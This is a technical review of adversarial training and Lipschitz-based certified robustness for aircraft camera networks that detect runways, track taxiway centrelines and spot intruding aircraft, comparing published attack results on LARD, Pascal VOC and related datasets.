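# Adversarial training and certified robustness of aircraft vision networks

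## Aircraft cameras, small image changes and two kinds of robustness claim

Neural networks that process images can make large errors when an image is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training and certified robustness are two remedies. In adversarial training, an attack alters the images during training so that the network learns from the altered versions. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit moves the output beyond a stated tolerance. Researchers have tried both on networks that use images from an aircraft's camera to find the runway during an approach, follow a centreline on the ground, or spot other aircraft in time to avoid them.

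### What the networks output

For landing, a detector takes a camera frame and outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the runway) with a confidence score. Other networks output keypoints, usually the image positions of the four runway corners. Ordinary geometry then converts the corners into a pose, the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. Some networks, such as the runway classifier in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), output only a class.

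The standard research example for taxiing is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system described in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). A camera on the right wing faces forward, and from each image the network estimates the cross-track error (how far the aircraft is left or right of the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline). A hand-written controller converts these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

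Collision avoidance also starts with a bounding box. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain in which a detector finds the other aircraft (the intruder) in the frame, the perception system estimates its position, and a controller picks a manoeuvre such as a climb or a descent.

The usefulness of a robustness guarantee depends on the type of output. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) sorts TaxiNet's offset into five bins and its heading into three, which makes the network a classifier. The central offset bin runs from −1.6 m to 1.6 m. Even with a proof that small image changes never push the output out of that bin, the underlying estimate could swing by up to 3.2 m, more than twice Boeing's tolerance. A shift from 1.5 m to 1.7 m would rule out such a proof but hardly matter to the aircraft.

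### From camera frame to aircraft position

The best-documented landing pipeline belongs to Daedalean, a Swiss company that flight-tested it in Florida in 2021 with researchers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) present. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The camera takes six frames a second, each 3000 × 4096 pixels. A detector network finds the runway and a tracker follows it between frames. Software expands the box around the runway to three times its size, crops the image to that region and resizes the crop to 128 × 128 pixels. A second network extracts the runway's geometry from the crop. A formula then computes the aircraft's pose from this geometry and the runway's true width, which comes from a database because a single camera cannot distinguish a wide runway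 far away from a narrow one nearby. A Kalman filter smooths the result by combining successive estimates with a model of the aircraft's motion.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) uses the same layout, in which the middle stage typically outputs the four corners. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), from the cargo company Xwing, uses one network for both the box and the corners.

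If the detector misses the runway, there is no crop and no guidance. If it mistakes something else for the runway, the second network receives a crop with no runway, and nobody has specified how it should behave on such an input. Balduzzi and colleagues leave that case to a separate monitor. A misplaced box is less serious. If "three times" refers to side length, a box of the right size can shift sideways by its own width and the crop will still contain the whole runway, though the second network may handle an off-centre runway less well.

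Errors in the corners are worse. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the altitude estimate depends on the angle between the runway's two sidelines, so a small corner error becomes a large altitude error. As a rough example, suppose a runway is 45 m wide and 3,000 m long, and an aircraft is 3,000 m short of it and 157 m up, with a level camera whose 1024-pixel frame spans 60 degrees. The near end of the runway is about 13 pixels wide in the image. Moving one near corner outward by one pixel lowers the height computed from the sidelines alone from 157 m to about 137 m. A solver that uses more evidence, or a sharper image, will reduce this error. Daedalean avoided corners partly for this reason and partly because trees can hide them. Its network outputs six other parameters, including the point where the sidelines meet and the distance from there to the runway threshold.

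Later stages catch some of these errors. Xwing's design includes a health monitor that checks whether the corners are geometrically consistent and whether the position has jumped. The Kalman filter averages out errors that vary from frame to frame, but it gives little protection against an error that is always in the same direction.

### Scoring a box

The usual measure of a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. If the predicted box is the right size but sits one third of its width too far to the side, it shares two thirds of its area with the true box. Together the two boxes cover four thirds of the area of one box, so the IoU is 0.5.

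Detector scores use IoU to determine which detections are correct. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over classes, so the two are equal when "runway" is the only class. Under mAP@50, a detection counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

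The score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. On the same images, one detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained scores 0.967 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.812 at 0.75. An attack that shifts every box by a quarter of its width, which gives an IoU of 0.6, would leave mAP@50 unchanged but sharply reduce mAP at 0.75. The measure also fits the landing pipeline only loosely, because a box that shifts by its full width has an IoU of zero, yet the crop around it may still contain the runway.

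### How large is a small change?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that the network's output goes wrong. "Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attack may make or that a proof covers. Researchers scale pixel values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and a norm condenses all the individual changes $\delta_i$ into a single size. Two norms dominate:

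$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm adds up the squares of all the changes and takes the root. A grey level is one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, or 1/255 of full scale, roughly 0.004. An image of four grey pixels is enough to see how the norms differ:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
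|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in grey levels | 50 | 120 | 121 | 200 | | |
| Faint change everywhere | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 2/255 ≈ 0.008 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |
| Stronger change in one place | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows the faint change and forbids the stronger one. An ℓ2 budget of 4/255 allows both.

Image size complicates comparisons between ℓ2 budgets. Changing every value by one grey level has an ℓ∞ norm of 1/255 whatever the image size, but its ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values. The ℓ2 norm is about 0.04 for an 8 × 16 greyscale image, 0.87 for a 128 × 128 colour crop, and 17 for a colour image of 2448 × 2648 pixels. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is therefore large for a thumbnail and tiny for a full camera frame. Neither norm corresponds directly to haze, glare or paint, so relating a budget to these effects requires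 a separate argument.

### Failed attacks and proofs

Suppose a network $f$ outputs a position, and $x$ is a camera image. The property that everyone would like to have is

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \tau$$

for every altered image $x'$, with τ the tolerance. For a classifier the right-hand side becomes "the class stays the same", and for a detector it might be "the IoU stays above 0.5".

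An empirical robustness claim is based on failed attacks on the network. These are most often white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the network, usually its gradients, to search for a harmful $x'$ within the budget. Finding one proves that the network isn't robust on that image, but a failed search is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a longer or cleverer search might have succeeded.

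A certificate is a guarantee that the property holds for every $x'$ in the set, so no attack inside the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof or for a counterexample. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the general form: the user specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier determines whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. Verifiers can also run out of time, or work with ranges too loose to decide. (Bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for each layer in turn, has this problem.)

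This leaves a gap between the two kinds of figure. Suppose an attack breaks the network on 30 of 100 test images and a verifier proves the property on 55, leaving 15 undecided. The truly robust share is then between 55%, the lower limit set by the verifier, and 70%, the upper limit set by the attack. The same network could therefore be reported as "70% robust" or "55% certified".

A certificate does not cover changes outside the set. Katz and colleagues object that bounded noise misses variations such as lighting and skid marks. Fremont and colleagues strengthen the objection by showing that TaxiNet fails in conditions that could easily arise at a real airport, as when the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame on a clear afternoon or a second runway crosses the first. A shadow changes the image by more than a bound of a few grey levels allows. Durand and colleagues are also sceptical that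 an adversary would tamper with image formation at an airport, but they argue that robustness to small variations still deserves attention because such variations occur in normal operation. In 2023 they judged formal verifiers slow and limited to small networks, and chose to estimate failure rates by sampling flight conditions.

### One image at a time

The property above is local: it covers only one image $x$ and the altered versions close to it, so a verifier needs a new proof for each image. When a paper reports that a network is "80% certified" at some budget, the 80% is a share of test images. It is not the probability of a safe flight or the share of attacks that the network withstands. At six frames a second, a two-minute approach produces 720 new images that are not in the test set. Whether the certified share carries over to those frames depends on how well the test images represent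 them, which is a statistical question that the proof does not address.

A certificate of this kind also guarantees only that the output is stable, not that it is correct. A network that gave the same wrong offset for every picture would get a perfect certified score. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, in discussing TaxiNet, that a perfect network would return the aircraft's true state, but a real one learns from a finite set of images and has no guarantee of accuracy. If the estimate on a clean image is 0.8 m off and a certificate allows 0.5 m of further drift, the estimate on the altered image can be up to 1.3 m from the truth. Certified figures should therefore be reported with the clean accuracy, which is the performance on unaltered images.

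### The datasets

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), first released in 2023, is a public set of runway images from the viewpoint of a landing aircraft. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) describes 14,433 training images of 2448 × 2648 pixels, rendered with Google Earth Studio from satellite imagery of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 other airports and only 103 frames from real landing videos. The dataset's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system should work, is narrow. It covers distances of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point on the runway, in clear daylight, with the runway fully visible and only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching. Each label gives the runway's four corners, so the same images can be used for both box detectors and keypoint networks. Ducoffe and colleagues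 knew of Daedalean's objection to corners but used them because a person can mark them on any video frame without data about the camera.

LARD 2.0 expands this to about 110,000 images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, covering 260 of the world's busier airports, many with several runways. The images come from three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator). They cover the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, still in ideal weather. Labels distinguish runways inside the ODD from those just outside it, and an extended score, e-mAP, avoids penalising a detector for finding runways just outside. Bougacha and colleagues also found that a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane and poorly on every other source, which is a reason for caution about any robustness figure from a single renderer.

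The name TaxiNet refers to several networks of very different sizes. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial taxiing network of this type, with a 360 × 200 colour input (216,000 numbers), around 100 layers and over two million parameters. The version in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image (128 numbers) and has three hidden layers with 32 units in total, a size chosen partly to make verification quicker. Katz and colleagues use the same small format, with 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in Washington State. Their steering law is $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, where $p$ is the offset and $\theta$ is the heading error. Because the law is linear, it can be merged into the network's last layer, so some results for the small network give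 their tolerance as a steering angle instead of in metres.

AVOIDDS, the intruder dataset, contains 72,000 X-Plane images, 64,800 for training and 7,200 for validation. They cover six cloud types, three types of intruder and four regions of the United States, at times between 08:00 and 17:00. The baseline detector of Smyers and colleagues reaches an mAP of 0.866. They also supply a simulator that flies whole encounters and counts near mid-air collisions, defined as simultaneous separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Once the detector finds the intruder, the simulator itself supplies the intruder's position, so missing an aircraft affects the result far more than slightly misplacing its box. Scores on still images predict the outcome of encounters only roughly. The detector was best at finding Boeing 737s, yet encounters with them ended in near mid-air collisions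 more often than encounters with one of the two smaller aircraft.

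## Attack experiments on adversarially trained detectors

The usual objective of adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, $x$ is a training image, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attack (the inner maximum) searches for the most harmful change δ within the budget, and training (the outer minimum) searches for weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

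Each training step does one and then the other. The software first holds the weights fixed and attacks the current network, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

The gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss. PGD moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any change that exceeds the budget. After K repetitions, the software updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, keeping the original label because the runway's position is unchanged. Each training step needs new attack images because the previous step changed the network.

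Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, note that solving the inner maximum directly is intractable. PGD finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one. The network learns to withstand the changes that the search finds, so training is less effective when the search is weak.

### Several losses to attack

A detector has at least two losses. The class loss is high when a box has the wrong label or too little confidence, and the box loss is high when the box is in the wrong place. Ordinary training minimises their sum. Some detectors add an objectness loss, which is high when the detector misjudges whether a box contains an object.

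An attacker can raise any of these, with different results. Vanishing attacks suppress correct boxes, fabrication attacks create false ones, and mislabelling attacks change the class. In the landing pipeline, a vanished or fabricated runway is worse than a box shifted slightly sideways. Mislabelling attacks don't apply to a detector whose only class is "runway".

Training against one loss can leave a detector vulnerable to attacks on the others, because the inner search tries to raise only that loss. The pixel changes that shift a box may look quite different from those that lower its confidence. Many detectors also compute class and position in separate final layers, so making one set of layers more robust does not necessarily protect the other. The MTD method addresses this by computing the class and position losses for each object and attacking whichever is larger. *Multi-task class-aware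 adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness* (2025) extends the idea to a third loss, confidence, for objects in overhead images.

Training against attacks on one loss gives some protection against attacks on another, since the final layers share a backbone, the large first part of the network that extracts features. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a medical-imaging study, training against the class loss alone also made the network better at locating its target under attack, and adding a location loss helped further. Li, Chen and Hu got a related result by starting from a backbone already adversarially trained as a classifier. With MTD training on top, one detector's mAP@50 (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 39.7 to 51.4 under a box attack and from 18.2 to 30.8 under a class attack. This protection is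 only partial, so testing just one loss is still not enough.

### The federated study on LARD

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on runway detection. In federated learning, several parties train copies of a network on their own images and share only the weight updates. This experiment had five parties, each with 2,800 images from the first version of LARD. Each party started with ViT-L/16, a 307-million-parameter image network already trained to find road lanes, then froze its weights and trained only 7.4 million additional ones.

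Each party trained on pairs of clean and attacked images. The training loss encouraged the network to produce similar features for both versions of an image. Clean and attacked images passed through separate normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network. The attacked images came from seven known algorithms, including PGD and its one-step relative, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

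| Average error | 2,221 synthetic images | 103 real images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacked images | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Attacked images, without the adversarial part of the training | 43.9% | 48.5% |

On these figures, adversarial training roughly halved the error under attack on synthetic images, and attacks added only two or three points to the finished network's error. How much robustness this shows depends on the strength of the attacks, but the paper gives neither a perturbation budget nor a number of attack steps. The same errors would show much more robustness with a budget of eight grey levels than with a budget of half a grey level. The paper also omits the clean error of the version without adversarial training, so we can't tell how much clean accuracy was lost.

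The error is the average of the errors in six quantities, such as along-track distance, vertical path angle and roll, expressed as a percentage. Li, Angelov and colleagues don't explain how they combine a distance and several angles into one percentage, so 21.4% cannot be converted to metres, a box overlap or a rate of missed runways.

The study used the same seven attack algorithms in training and testing, so it did not test an attack that the network had never seen. It reported only the average over all seven, which could conceal one very damaging attack among six mild ones. It also did not test an attack designed around the defence, which matters because the network uses separate normalisation layers. The paper does not describe how the network would choose between these layers for a camera frame of unknown origin. If the test software used information about which images were attacked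 to make that choice, the scores are too favourable.

### Airport cameras, drones and taxiways

Tang and Li (2024), in *Robust Airport Surface Object Detection Based on Graph Neural Network*, trained detectors to find aeroplanes and vehicles in airport surveillance video, which shows the airport operator's view. The dataset has only 143 images, with about 14 used for testing in each of three random splits. They also used LEVIR, a set of about 3,800 overhead images from Google Earth. During training, they attacked images with a single step against the box loss, and added the loss on the attacked images, weighted by 0.2, to the ordinary loss on clean images.

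Adversarial training raised the mAP@50 of YOLOv5s, a small standard detector, under attack from 31.5 to 45.7 on the airport images and from 49.2 to 76.0 on LEVIR. Clean scores also rose, from 78.6 to 83.3 and from 93.7 to 94.3. This is unusual, since all the adversarial training schemes reviewed in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lowered accuracy. Tang and Li attribute the gain to the extra variety in the training images, which helps most when the dataset is small. A weak one-step attack with a low weight probably acts more as data augmentation than as a defence.

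The test attack also targeted only the box loss, so the results don't show whether an attacker could make the detector miss an aeroplane entirely. Even for attacks on the box loss, mAP@50 is a loose measure. On the stricter mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the trained detector's score on the airport images fell from 38.4 to 12.5 under attack. The paper doesn't give a value for ε.

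There is even less evidence for airborne cameras. As of October 2026, no adversarially trained network from 2025 or 2026 for intruders, drones or taxiways appears to have a published perturbation budget. Papers on these tasks often use "robust" in another sense. In *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), it means finding drones against cluttered backgrounds, and in *YOLO-RAW* (2025), finding them in bad weather.

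The taxiing network in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) trains on images with random rather than adversarial changes: brightness and contrast shifts of up to 0.2, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If that noise applies to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, its ℓ2 norm on a 240 × 320 colour image is about 4.8. An attack of that size could cause large errors, but random noise spreads over 230,400 directions, almost none of which affect the output. Training on such noise may help with a grainy sensor, but it gives little reason to expect resistance to PGD.

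*ARMOR* (2026) hardens a detector for aerial imagery against printed patches on car roofs seen from a fixed camera. An attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount but leaves the rest of the image alone, so the patch's area limits the attack, and no pixel norm describes it well.

### The cost in accuracy

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how much adversarial training reduces a detector's performance. The team trained the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), a common research design, on Pascal VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 object categories. They mainly studied a detector with a limited Lipschitz constant, which they also combined with adversarial training, but they included ordinary SSDs for comparison. They trained using MTD with an ℓ2 budget of 1, then attacked with a budget of 5. On a 300 × 300 colour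 image, a budget of 5 can change every value by about 2.5 grey levels.

| mAP@50 on Pascal VOC | Ordinary SSD | Adversarially trained, with batch normalisation | Adversarially trained, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.7 | 46.6 | 64.1 |
| Attack on the class loss | 0.8 | 7.5 | 16.8 |
| Attack on the box loss | 1.7 | 24.9 | 33.3 |
| DAG attack | 0.0 | 11.1 | 15.1 |
| Fabrication attack | 0.7 | 22.5 | 32.6 |
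| Vanishing attack | 0.9 | 21.9 | 33.1 |
| Mislabelling attack | 0.5 | 30.3 | 38.4 |

Adversarial training lowered the score of the better of the two trained detectors by 14.6 points on clean images, but raised its score under the vanishing attack from 0.9 to 33.1, about half its clean score. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from each batch of training images, made both the clean and the attacked scores worse. It may not explain the whole gap, since the version with it followed the original MTD procedure and the two versions used different optimisers.

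The MTD-trained detector resisted vanishing and fabrication attacks about as well as the box attack, although its training used only the class and box losses. Its resistance also carried over to a budget five times larger. The class attack still did far more damage than the box attack, even though training included both. This may be partly because the scoring metric, mAP@50, tolerates small box shifts but not a collapse in confidence.

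Li, Chen and Hu measured a larger loss of clean accuracy on the same photographs, using a much larger ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Plain adversarial training lowered the clean score of SSD from 76.2 to 54.8 and that of Faster R-CNN, a larger design, from 80.4 to 58.5. Starting Faster R-CNN from a backbone that others had already adversarially trained brought its clean score back to 69.7, recovering just over half of the loss, and raised its score under the class attack from 19.0 to 32.2.

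These results don't transfer directly to runways, because a LARD image usually contains one very small object, while a Pascal VOC photograph may show several large ones from 20 categories. Lébé and colleagues attacked runway detectors but did not adversarially train any. It would be straightforward to adversarially train an ordinary runway detector with a stated training budget and report its box scores on clean and attacked images, but this experiment seems to be missing from the literature.

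### The cost in computing

Ordinary training uses one forward and one backward pass through the network per update. An attack with K steps adds K more of each, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation. Computation in a convolutional network also grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, and a 1024 × 1024 image has about 11.6 times as many as a 300 × 300 one. With ten attack steps, a detector that takes one day to train normally at 300 × 300 would take about 128 days to train adversarially at 1024 × 1024 on the same hardware.

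Li, Chen and Hu used FreeAT, a less compute-intensive method that goes over each batch several times (four, in their case) and uses every backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels. This updates the network and the attack together, and the total computation was similar to that of standard training. The attack used in each update is weaker than a full PGD search, so the trained network needs to be tested against a strong attack afterwards.

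Testing also takes a lot of computation. Lébé and colleagues found it impractical to attack all of the roughly 52,000 LARD test images at 1024 pixels, so they used a random sample of 1,000. At 40 PGD steps per image, the full set would have required about two million forward and backward passes for each attack on each network.

Adversarial training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the finished network runs as fast on the aircraft as an ordinary one of the same design. The flight computer has to do more computation only if designers choose a larger network to recover accuracy, which is tempting. In the federated LARD study, going from a backbone of 22 million parameters to one of 307 million cut the error on attacked synthetic images from 26.6% to 21.4%. At six frames a second, the whole pipeline has about 167 milliseconds per frame, and a backbone with 14 times the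 parameters takes up much more of that time.

### Judging an attack evaluation

Adversarial training can make a network robust to little beyond the specific attack used in training. The clearest case among detectors is RobustDet, which uses a small discriminator to classify images as clean or attacked and adjusts the network's filters accordingly. Its developers reported an mAP@50 of 41.5 under a class attack on Pascal VOC, with almost no loss on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu tested the released code and weights with the same perturbation budget of 8/255, changing only the PGD step size. The score fell to 0.7, compared with 1.3 for a detector with no defence.

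The earlier tests used a step as large as the whole budget, ε. Starting from a clean image, such an attack can change each pixel only by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the search is very coarse. Steps of ε/4 allow nine values and let the attack build up gradually. The discriminator recognised only large changes, so it missed a series of small ones. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* still uses the original scores and ranks RobustDet above MTD on both clean and attacked images.

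This casts some doubt on the airport-surface results. Tang and Li's attack formula uses the same ε for the step size and the limit on the total change. If their five-step test attack followed that formula, it had the same weakness that made RobustDet look more robust than it was.

Trying several step sizes is one way to check whether an attack is strong enough, and trying more steps is another. When Tang and Li increased the number of steps from five to ten on LEVIR, the score of their own adversarially trained detector dropped from 77.3 to 68.3. If the score is still falling as steps are added, the search has not finished, and the detector's real robustness is lower than the last score. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) plots detector scores against the number of attack steps, so readers can see whether the curve has flattened.

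Attacking the detector at a range of budgets also helps to reveal broken attacks. With a large enough ε, an attacker can turn the image uniform grey, so a score that stays high at a huge budget points to a broken attack. The sweep also shows how robust the detector is beyond its training budget, where results vary. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), detectors trained at 2/255 and attacked at 8/255 missed 70% of malicious samples in one variant and all of them in another. Training the first variant at 8/255 cut its miss rate to 9%. Malware features differ greatly from photographs, and the SSD of Lébé and colleagues was much more robust outside its training budget, so robustness at larger budgets has to be measured for each network.

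The attacker should also know about the defence. *DRIFT* (2025) treats scores under attacks that ignore the defence as an upper bound on robustness, and *ARMOR* reports these attacks separately from those that account for it. Accounting for ordinary adversarial training is simple because PGD needs only the gradients of the final network. If a design has a discriminator or two sets of normalisation layers, the attack has to run through those parts as well.

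Finally, at least one test should use a type of attack that was absent from training. In a road-vehicle example, *SABER* (2025) fine-tuned a detector for two epochs on data containing 10% PGD images, then placed a printable-style 3D object in the scene. The detector still failed badly, although its adversarial training was light compared with that in the other experiments here. An unfamiliar change in an aircraft camera's images is more likely to come from glare or rain than from a hostile object, and resistance to PGD does not necessarily carry over to glare or rain.

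## Attack experiments on Lipschitz-constrained runway detectors

Instead of training a network against particular attacks, researchers can build it so that no small change, whatever its source, can move the output far. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the most that its output can change per unit change of its input:

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

If $L$ is 1 and an image change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2, the network's scores move by at most 0.2.

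### Building a network with a known constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an easy upper bound. If one layer can double a change and the next can triple it, the two together can enlarge it at most six times. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (October 2026) point out that this bound is typically far too high for a network trained in the ordinary way. Sixteen layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 65,536, whereas layers with a constant of 1 give a bound of 1 at any depth.

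The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer, including a convolution, is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input. Dividing the weights by this number makes the constant 1, but inputs outside the most-stretched direction may then shrink at every layer, as may the gradients used in training. An orthogonal layer avoids this by keeping all the stretch factors, called singular values, at 1.

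Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD, their constrained version of SSD, from convolutions of this kind. The software rearranges each kernel into a matrix $M$, rescales it, and repeats

$$M_{t+1} = \tfrac{3}{2}M_t - \tfrac{1}{2}M_t M_t^{\top} M_t$$

Each step turns a singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A further scaling factor keeps the Lipschitz constant of the whole convolution at 1 or below.

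The activation and pooling layers also affect the network's Lipschitz bound. ReLU, the usual activation, has a constant of 1, but it discards part of the signal by replacing negative values with zero. LipSSD instead uses GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups and so preserves their norm. GroupSort turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), whereas ReLU would give (0, 3). For pooling, LipSSD takes the square root of the sum of squares in each block, so a block of 3, 4, 0 and 0 becomes 5. This ℓ2 pooling preserves gradient norms only if the blocks don't overlap, and SSD has one max-pooling layer with overlapping 3 × 3 blocks. Lébé and colleagues left that layer unchanged. Each value falls into as many as nine blocks, so the layer's constant is √9 = 3, which triples the bound for everything after it.

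The Lipschitz constraint rules out ordinary transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. The orthogonality constraint also prevented the team from starting with pretrained weights.

### From margin to certified radius

For a classifier, a known constant leads directly to a certificate. Let the margin $M$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The smallest change in the scores that closes this gap lowers the winner by $M/2$ and raises the runner-up by $M/2$, and the ℓ2 norm of that change is

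$$\sqrt{(M/2)^2+(M/2)^2} = M/\sqrt{2}$$

An image change δ moves the scores by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, so the predicted class cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With scores of 0.72 and 0.38 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin is 0.34 and the certified radius is 0.24. With a constant of 3, the same scores give a radius of 0.08. Each calculation needs only one pass through the network.

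A large margin gives a classifier little robustness unless its Lipschitz constant is small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one 32 × 32 photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 reduces it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, with a margin of only 0.34.

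### Results on LARD

Lébé and colleagues trained their runway detectors on about 57,000 images from LARD 2.0 at 1024 × 1024 pixels, without adversarial training. They measured clean scores on the full test set and attacked the sample of 1,000 images with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. Spread evenly over the frame, that budget would change each colour value by about a seventh of a grey level. The SLipSSD variant has rescaled layers that give it a larger Lipschitz constant. They also constrained FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes directly from positions in the feature maps instead of adjusting preset candidate boxes.

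| mAP@50 on LARD | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | Fabrication attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

LipSSD lost only 0.3 points on clean images and tripled the score under the vanishing attack, but that was still only half its clean score. LipFCOS was far more robust but lost 7.7 points on clean images. That loss would affect every flight, while the added robustness would help only when an image contained a harmful change.

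Box-loss attacks did the most damage to both constrained detectors. One likely reason is that Lébé and colleagues left the final box layers unconstrained. Another is that the runways are small. When a box is only a dozen pixels wide, a shift of a few pixels can push the IoU below 0.5. On KITTI, a road dataset with objects of various sizes, LipSSD scored 76.8 on clean images and still scored 70.4 under the box-loss attack at the same budget and resolution. Because the landing pipeline tolerates small box shifts, the mAP@50 figures probably overstate the practical harm of these attacks.

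The attacks look reasonably strong. PGD ran for 40 steps and the fabrication and vanishing attacks ran for 50. The team chose these step counts so that every attack reached its full budget. The constrained layers are also designed to preserve gradients, so PGD should have useful ones to follow.

In the fabrication attacks, the image changes that created false runways looked mostly like unstructured noise for SSD, but more often followed runway-like structures in the scene for LipSSD. Lébé and colleagues present this as a qualitative observation from examples.

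### Temperature and training time

The designer can trade accuracy for robustness with one number, the temperature τ, in the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\tau F(x),\,y\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which converts scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 0.2. With τ = 1, its probability is 0.55, so training can still reduce the loss a lot by widening the margin. With τ = 20, the probability is already 0.98, and most of the remaining loss comes from images that the network gets wrong. A high τ therefore favours accuracy, and a low τ favours wide margins. (Brau and colleagues divide the scores by their temperature instead of multiplying, so in their formula a high value favours robustness.)

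Lébé and colleagues trained several SLipSSD networks on Pascal VOC at different temperatures and found this trade-off under the vanishing attack. It also appeared under the box-loss attack, even though only the class loss includes the temperature. They suggest that the temperature changes the features in the shared backbone.

Robustness came with a much larger loss of clean accuracy on Pascal VOC than on LARD. The clean score was 78.7 for SSD, 65.1 for SLipSSD and 56.6 for LipSSD. Under a vanishing attack with a budget of 3, the order reversed, with scores of 2.2, 19.5 and 37.4. The loss on LARD may therefore be small because the task has a single class and fairly uniform scenes, and it might be larger for a detector that also has to recognise aircraft and vehicles.

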